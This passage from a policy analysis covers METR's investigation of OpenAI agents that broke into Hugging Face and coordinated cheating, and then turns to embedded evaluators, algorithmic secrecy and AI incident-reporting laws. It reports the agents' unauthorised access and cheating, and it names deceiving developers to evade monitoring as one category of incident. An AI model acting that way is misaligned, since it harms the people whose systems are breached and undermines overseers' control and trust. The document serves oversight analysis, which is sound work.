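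OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually gave it about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. The team also got more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

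The extra data changed what the investigators believed. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating. A team that stopped after two days would have unknowingly published a less accurate account.

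METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for outside experts to be able to run the models and analyze the training data in such cases.

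OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could publish. It agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They could also state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

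A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR, by contrast, called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both judgements are reasonable, because OpenAI shared far more than it had to but still decided which questions the investigators could ask.

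### Evaluators who work inside the company

Testing a model just before release can be too late to prevent an incident, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't learn about by testing the model. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

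Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have editorial independence.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve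 the full text of reports.

By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to much better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Other evaluators get less, under a system of three tiers that Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

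| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

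Reuters reports that even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The limit on architecture could matter a great deal, because METR relied on information about it when concluding in May that companies could monitor their models' reasoning. Anthropic might still answer a specific question about architecture, but METR would again be taking the company's word. The UA.News summary instead lists architecture only among the things Anthropic can have removed from a report, which would be less of a problem.

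OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did.

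Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers evaluators some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, rather than the access an employee has. This partly recreates the problem Cotra had with her questionnaire, because someone must decide in advance what an evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

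### Who chooses the auditors and who pays them

The companies have chosen all these evaluators themselves, and in one case the company is also paying. Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic said at the time that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a test Accenture would clearly fail.

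Goodfire's role at OpenAI is also hard to call an audit. The company will study the insides of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it does little to help the public judge OpenAI.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it does accept free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 during the OpenAI investigation. Its dependence on access matters more, because it can't do this work unless companies keep inviting it in. Its investigators knew that a harsh August report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR is probably among the most independent evaluators available,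 so the pressure on others is likely to be at least as strong.

Written standards have not solved the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independence (AEF-1). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions overlook recent employment at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. They also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The forum could fix these gaps by tightening its rules, but Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being invited back. Rules about the evaluator's finances won't remove that incentive as long as the company decides whom to invite.

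Filtered transparency would let governments send the auditors, so an American company could not turn away a Chinese auditor, who would have little reason to please it. Such an auditor might exaggerate the dangers of American models or pass on their methods, and an American auditor might have the opposite bias. Having both present helps with disputes between the two countries but does less for everyone else. The AI Futures Project gives the example of several American companies training the same political slant into their models. The American auditors might be too busy to notice or might share the slant, and the Chinese auditors might notice it and not care.

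### Whether six people are enough

A small team can't read everything an AI company produces. Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts that METR received from OpenAI. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

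The auditors gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says had much worse judgement than human researchers and whose work was difficult to check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. A small audit team therefore depends on the company for tools as well as evidence. A bigger team would still need help from AI, but it could check more of the results by hand.

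Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to stationing government examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company because banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up, but he would still rather have them there. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

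More auditors would help, but they would also weaken the secrecy that makes this position attractive. Each could remember a valuable algorithm and take it to a later job. Six auditors add little to the risk at a company whose own staff can already leave with its secrets, but hundreds, many of them working for a rival government, would add much more.

### What auditors can say when they disagree

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Under a similar rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

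These rules make it harder for a company to hide bad news, but readers still can't settle a dispute about the evidence. Suppose METR concludes that a training method makes a model more deceptive, and Anthropic removes the details because they would reveal its architecture. METR could publish its conclusion and say the missing details support it, while Anthropic could say METR misunderstood them. An outside scientist would have to decide whom to trust, whereas under total research transparency she could look at the code and run the experiment.

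What employees say is even harder to publish. Apollo can't use information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report that. So if an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would at least make it easier for employees to speak freely.

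Evaluators sometimes criticise the companies that host them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. A company can accept that kind of criticism much more easily than a finding that the risk is high and an expensive training run should stop. METR could publish such a finding under its agreement with Anthropic, but it has no power to stop the run, and Anthropic would still decide whether to invite METR back.

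## The case for keeping algorithms secret

People who want to keep algorithms secret think a company's methods are worth more than any single model it has trained, and that publishing them would give away an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. They also think far too many people can already explain these methods to a rival, and each auditor who understands how the company trains its models adds one more.

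A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately but gets only that model, while one who learns a better way to train models can use it on every later model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train it further. A rival that had learned this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more useful, provided it had the chips and engineers to do so, though the technique alone would not have given it a product to sell.

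Small advantages also accumulate. According to the same report, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods are sixteen months ahead of a competitor's needs a quarter as much compute for the same result. It loses that advantage if the competitor learns the methods.

### The argument for a national project

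Harris and Harris (2025) argue for secrecy in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Until the companies are secure, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose", because China can take whatever the companies discover.

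Researchers at AI companies have said that a single idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. In a hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to train with published methods costs $1 billion with stolen ones.

They also think today's secrecy excludes the wrong people. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do spy on them. China may therefore sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does.

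Most of Harris and Harris's evidence of leaks comes from unnamed sources. A former intelligence official told them that China had acquired unpublished Google research, in cases that are not public. They also cite a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese companies. This makes it likely that some secrets have leaked, but it doesn't show that China has all of them, which they recommend assuming.

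Harris and Harris's clearest example of a simple and valuable idea comes from China. They estimate that three techniques made DeepSeek's training more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek then published the techniques, which Harris and Harris welcome, but they write that America "shouldn't return the favor". The example shows how valuable a simple idea can be, but also that a rival may come up with such ideas without stealing them.

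Harris and Harris want the government to prepare for a national project to build superintelligence, with new datacenters designed for security from the start. A commission on US-China relations went further, calling in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She describes how the government might create such a program by using the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its contracts, although people disagree about whether that would work in practice. She takes no position on whether the government should do it.

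People who worry mainly about losing control of AI have their own reason to support secrecy. A country that is two years ahead can spend some of that time making its systems safe, while a country with a rival close behind may feel unable to stop. Harris and Harris make this argument, but it works only if the leader uses the time for safety. They report that many of the company insiders they interviewed don't expect their managers to act on signs that a model is deceiving people.

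Security measures can also shrink the lead they are meant to protect. Harris and Harris would have the project ask its staff where their relatives live and where they have travelled, monitor their communications, and inspect their personal phones and laptops. One reason they give is that Chinese intelligence pressures people by punishing their relatives in China. But a senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading companies come from abroad, and that a fairly high share are Chinese nationals. A project that turned many of them away would lose some of its best people.

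An AGI project might lose some researchers by moving to a remote site, which Harris and Harris recommend because spies can eavesdrop more easily on an office in a crowded city. They expect many researchers to accept the move because those researchers see their work as a calling. They also warn that falling behind China because of burdensome security rules would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft.

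### Why good ideas are hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would have to do to keep a technique from a particular kind of thief. They do not argue for secrecy, and they leave it to others to decide which techniques to keep secret. They think some ideas deserve protection and that companies could share others to advance science.

The RAND team based its account on published research and a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts attending in person and ten contributing remotely in their own time. The experts rated how feasible each way of stealing an idea would be for attackers with different resources, and how well various precautions would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed level of protection was too weak or too strict, and interviewed eight experts about their reasoning.

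The result is a careful summary of expert opinion, but it doesn't measure how often secrets leak. Most of the experts specialised in security or intelligence, and the team lists only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge how to stop spies than how much doing so would harm research.

How hard an idea is to guard depends partly on its size. A researcher can memorise a trick that takes a few sentences to explain, but stealing a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code requires copying files. An idea is also harder to guard when more employees need it to do their jobs, because any of them could leak it.

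A company that wants to keep an idea secret has to protect it in code, documents, slides and people's memories. Some ideas can't be kept secret once the company sells a product that uses them, because they are visible from outside. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished product, but competitors could easily notice when models began to reason at length before answering, and start building similar models.

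The RAND team found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, depends on an attention mechanism simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The team lists 44 ways a secret can get out, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. They include hacking, break-ins, surveillance, compromised suppliers and recruiting staff as spies. The experts worried most about people, including loyal employees who say too much at a conference or over dinner. Even an amateur could exploit some of these weaknesses, because they depend more on the company's carelessness than on the thief's skill.

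A company's own AI tools are another risk, because an assistant that can search all of the company's code might show an employee work she isn't allowed to see. This will get harder to prevent as companies let AI do more of their research, since an AI that helps many teams needs access to much of the work the company wants to keep separate.

### From two-step logins to living on site

The RAND team defines five insight security levels, or ISLs. Each should stop a particular class of attacker and includes the precautions of the levels below it.

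| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds to daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, encrypted disks and software that looks for intruders |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training; formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Codenamed compartments with separate confidentiality agreements; no personal devices for research; clear desks; software that flags unusual behaviour |
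| ISL4 | A state agency that uses 100 people for a year and up to $10 million | Permission for foreign travel; disclosure of risky relationships; searches on the way out; remote work only from approved offices |
| ISL5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated facilities; no remote work; stricter travel limits; possibly living on site; no staff shared between the most sensitive compartments |

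A careful company already does almost everything the first two levels require. ISL3 is more inconvenient, but defence contractors work in much the same way.

At ISL4 the company begins to review its employees' papers and social media posts, and to ask about relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them. People in the most trusted jobs must take holidays, so that whoever fills in for them can notice anything odd. The company may give people slightly different versions of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever received it. Engineers can't use AI coding assistants that send data to another company.

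At ISL5, researchers may discuss the most sensitive ideas only inside approved buildings, and the company might require them to live at the site or next to it. The company would also buy equipment for different compartments from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier couldn't expose them all. Building and staffing such a place could take years and would probably require the government's help. Even then, the RAND team says only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

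Chinese companies may already be adopting some of these restrictions. Harris and Harris cite a report that DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets.

The workshop's experts largely agreed on the first two levels, on the need to divide secrets into compartments, and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against foreign states.

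They also disagreed about whether the highest levels of security justify the disruption to research. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be very disruptive. They still disagreed about how much a company's algorithms are worth protecting, which security experts can't settle on their own.

### What compartments hide from a company's own staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, to show how compartments work. She chooses training data. Another team at her company has found a way to train models with much less compute, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. If the company has no compartments, she asks a colleague in a chat program, and he pastes the whole method into a channel that dozens of people can read. This is convenient for her, but it also makes the method easier for a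 spy to steal.

At ISL2 she asks her manager, who gets a summary from the other team's leader. At ISL3 the summary leaves out the techniques, and monitoring software flags the exchange because the two compartments have never shared anything.

At ISL5 she doesn't even know who works on the method. She sends her request through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and at least two staff members must carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

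If researchers are kept in separate compartments, a spy who recruited someone working on data would learn very little about the training method. But that researcher would also know too little about the method to do her job well. She couldn't quickly ask a follow-up question, and she might never discover that the method works badly with some of her data. The RAND team acknowledges that keeping people in one compartment is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

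Compartments can also make safety problems harder to find. Suppose Dr. Chen knows that the new training data include many examples of successful lying, and the other team knows that its method makes models much better at imitating what they read. Neither fact is very alarming alone, but someone who knew both might want to stop the training run. At ISL5, perhaps only a few senior managers would know both, and they might have the most to lose from a delay.

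METR's small group missed points in its first risk report until more colleagues saw the evidence, which shows that this worry is realistic. The RAND team includes whistleblower protection among the measures at ISL2, but that only helps employees who have enough access to notice a problem.

### Keeping researchers and auditors inside

The algorithmic security regime in AI 2040 would be stricter still, because neither researchers nor auditors could leave the datacenter or report on the work inside. If a Chinese auditor could go home for a week, he could tell his government how the American company trained its models. The AI Futures Project rates even this regime as only "maybe" able to protect algorithms from the most capable states.

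How long people would have to stay depends on how quickly their knowledge becomes outdated. The RAND team notes that some techniques give a company an advantage for weeks and others for years. A researcher who wanted to leave could perhaps stop working and wait on site until her knowledge was obsolete. But Plan A would deliberately slow the discovery of new algorithms, so her knowledge would take longer to become obsolete and she would have to wait longer.

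The main drawback is that everyone outside must trust the auditors. Suppose a Chinese auditor believes an American company is running a forbidden experiment, and his American colleague believes the experiment is allowed. Even if the rules let each of them send home a simple yes or no, neither government could look at the code to see who was right. The governments could send in more experts, but those experts would also have to stay inside, and the governments would again have to take their word for it.

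The auditors' judgement might also change over time. Auditors who live beside a project's researchers for years may come to share their hopes for it, and a government that receives no evidence would have trouble noticing the change.

ISL5 would need some changes before two rival governments could use it. At that level, only people cleared by a single country may see certain algorithms, and the project doesn't routinely share them with foreign governments. Having Chinese auditors in an American datacenter would break this rule. Algorithmic security therefore has to rely much more on keeping people inside than on choosing trustworthy people. This might keep an algorithm from covert projects elsewhere, but not from the other side's auditors.

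### Who would oversee a secret project

An American national project could keep out foreign auditors, but it would still need someone to oversee it. Harris and Harris point out that secrecy requires the project to limit how many people know about its major decisions, and that those few people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built.

Harris and Harris suggest that several leaders should have to approve major decisions, each responsible for a different concern, such as security or control of the AI. They also suggest that overseers talk directly to researchers. They say some AI companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen" to filter what the government hears.

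Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Researchers could formally object to a decision through a representative who would keep their names private, and the project would have to record and resolve the objection.

For emergencies, she suggests something like CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

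These safeguards would make a secret project safer, but they all depend on people inside it. If a board member thought her colleagues had misjudged a risk, she couldn't show the evidence to an independent scientist. A fast channel to the president wouldn't help much if nobody in the project had recognised the danger.

Harris and Harris want the United States to publicly commit to as much transparency and democratic oversight as it can, partly because this would make its project more credible than China's. Citizens probably couldn't check that commitment if the project kept its methods and main decisions secret. They could at least know that the project existed, since Harris and Harris say its datacenters would use too much energy to hide. Only what happened inside the datacenters could be kept secret.

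### What happened to the Manhattan Project's secrets

The US government built the atomic bomb while telling only a few leaders in Congress about it. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, dropped his questions about the project at the war secretary's request. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

Soviet intelligence had a spy at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come with the British delegation, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

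Los Alamos had many of the restrictions that RAND lists at its highest security levels. The site was remote and fenced, its scientists lived there, and censors read their mail. But Fuchs could drive to Santa Fe to meet the courier. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, also insisted that its scientists be able to discuss one another's work, because he thought they would solve problems faster. The case supports the AI Futures Project's view that a project can't reliably protect its ideas if people may come and go. It also suggests that the leaders of a difficult research project will be reluctant to enforce strict compartments.

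Secrecy may still have delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat. The Soviet Union needed four years after Fuchs's report to test its bomb, partly because it had to obtain uranium and build reactors. A country that steals an algorithm also needs chips to use it. China already has many, so it could probably benefit from a stolen training method much sooner.

Secrecy worked best against people who followed the rules, such as members of Congress, and AI companies could easily repeat this result. A company that stops at ISL2 or ISL3 can keep its methods from the public and most academics, but it shouldn't expect to keep them from a major state. The public then loses the chance to check the company's work, while China may get the algorithms anyway. A government that wants to use secrecy to preserve a lead over China therefore has to be willing to impose something like ISL4 or ISL5, along with the restrictions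 on researchers.

Moderate protection makes more sense against criminals and terrorists. The RAND team points out that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small group to use on models anyone can download. If such a technique made it easier to build a weapon, ISL3 might keep it from most people who would want to steal it.

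## The case for limited reports required by law

A company that keeps its training methods secret can still tell outsiders how it manages risk. It can publish a safety policy, report how each new model did in tests for dangerous abilities, and notify the authorities of serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require roughly this, and the European Union's AI Act has similar rules. None of the American laws would require a company to disclose that it had found a way to train the same model with 20 percent less compute.

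Supporters of limited reporting laws think the public can learn what it most needs to know from these reports with few drawbacks, while companies keep their trade secrets and officials get no standing right to look through a company's research.

### Why legislators chose short reports

Several of the largest AI companies were publishing safety policies before any law required them to. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, that some developers still weren't giving the public enough consistent information. It wanted to make the better companies' practice the minimum for all frontier developers without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

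SB 53 also makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own safety policy. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If it breaks the framework or misleads people about following it, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Officials can hold the company to its own promises without having to decide what a safe training method looks like. But the company writes those promises and can weaken them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

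The claim that these reports cost little is well supported for big companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that companies already complying with the California and New York laws should expect no significant new spending on the Illinois law for more than a year. This estimate is more credible because a law firm has more reason to exaggerate its clients' compliance work than to play it down. Companies can also put the required information about a new model in its system card, the safety document that many already publish at release.

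When California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed it closely. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker told reporters that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

New York's final law is much less strict than the original bill, which allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and required annual safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. For the smallest company that could be fined, with revenue of $500 million a year, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

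### What companies must report

The table compares the final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) with California's SB 53 and the rules for general-purpose models in the *EU AI Act*. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
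|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Public; changes within 30 days | Public; changes within 30 days | Public; changes within 30 days | No duty in the Act to publish one |
| Report on a new model | Public, at or before release | Public, at or before release | Public, at or before release | Summary of training content to the public; technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request |
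| Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Emergency Management Agency, every three months or on an agreed schedule | No regular report |
| Serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | The new AI office, within 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" |
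| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Notice of a very large model | None | None | None | European Commission, within two weeks |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly; redacted report to the public and the state within 30 days of the company receiving it | No duty in the Act |
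| What the company may redact from published documents | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same as California | Same as California | Documentation goes to regulators, who must keep trade secrets confidential |

Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework, report on internal use or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and, when it releases the model, publish basic facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. But the fines for failing to report apply only to the large companies. An AGI project that sells nothing could spend billions of dollars on research and avoid most of these duties.

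In all three states, a company that redacts a published document must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. A reader can at least see that something is missing, and an investigator might later be able to get the original.

In Illinois, auditors will see more than state officials do. A company must give auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but it may make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The state gets the audit report only with the company's redactions, even if the attorney general asks for it. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some anyway.

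The auditors will check whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting, and will assess its internal controls. They do not have to judge whether the company's framework is good enough, so a company could pass with a weak one. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.

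European regulators can ask for more than any American state can. They may request technical documentation on how a company trained and tested its model. A company can also join a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter commits it to writing a safety framework and reporting to the AI Office on its riskiest models. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies may rely on such codes to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.

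### Which incidents count

The three state laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
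- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception.

Almost everyone in this debate fears that a foreign intelligence agency will copy a company's best model. Under the definition, the company would not have to report that theft as a critical safety incident if nobody got hurt.

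It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries, so any duty to report it would probably have depended on the fourth category. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents hadn't deceived the company, or that the incident arose in a test. A regulator could have answered that the test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to elicit deception.

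The EU's definition is broader. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no deadline in days for the report, which leaves companies and regulators to argue about what counts as undue delay.

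New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the company decides that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the company can't gain time by postponing its formal decision. Illinois uses the same test of reasonable belief.

The public won't see these incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. Officials will instead publish anonymised totals once a year, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. People may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were involved.

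### Training runs and models that stay inside the company

A company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. It could therefore use the model in its own research for a year without publishing a report on it.

Some duties do apply to a model used only inside the company. The company's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and the company must report critical incidents even if they happen internally. Every few months it must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of these risks. The summaries are confidential, so the public can read about the company's general approach but not its findings.

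None of the three states requires a company to announce a training run. New York and Illinois come closest, because from January 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model there. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so officials can't learn from it that a run has begun.

There may also be a gap during training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Halfway through a run, a model may not have reached that number, and a company could argue that the incident rules don't yet apply to it.

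The EU can learn about a model earlier. According to a guide by SAIG, a company must notify the authorities within two weeks once its model reaches 10²⁵ operations or the company can reasonably expect it to. Companies plan large runs in advance, so they will often know before training begins that a model will reach this threshold.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. The run would pass the EU's threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29. If the company knew on the first day how large the run would be, European officials should hear about it by day 14. California's officials might first learn of the model from a confidential summary months later, and the public might not learn of it until its release.

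This advantage may disappear if the company plans to keep the model to itself. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, from the Act's introductory text, does cover serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. These provisions are compatible if the company intends to sell the model in Europe, but they give regulators much less basis for requiring reports if it wants the model only for its own research.

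### The federal rule that reached training runs

The US government briefly required companies to report large training runs. The requirement came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which a government might also use to set up a national AI project. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any current or planned training run using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model weights and how the models did in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

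In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on the training runs they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. The state laws kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the requirement to report planned runs.

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, which is too short to show whether the information improved any decisions. But it does show that a government can ask when a training run happens and how large it is without asking for the algorithm. A state that wanted to strengthen SB 53 could add the same requirement and still let companies keep their methods secret.

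### The draft federal law and the White House accord

The Trump administration initially tried to stop states from regulating AI. The president issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reports.

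In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says the bill would impose reporting duties similar to those in California and New York and require stronger audits than Illinois does. The Commerce Department's testing centre would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. The auditors would judge whether a company followed its own framework and whether it was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe.

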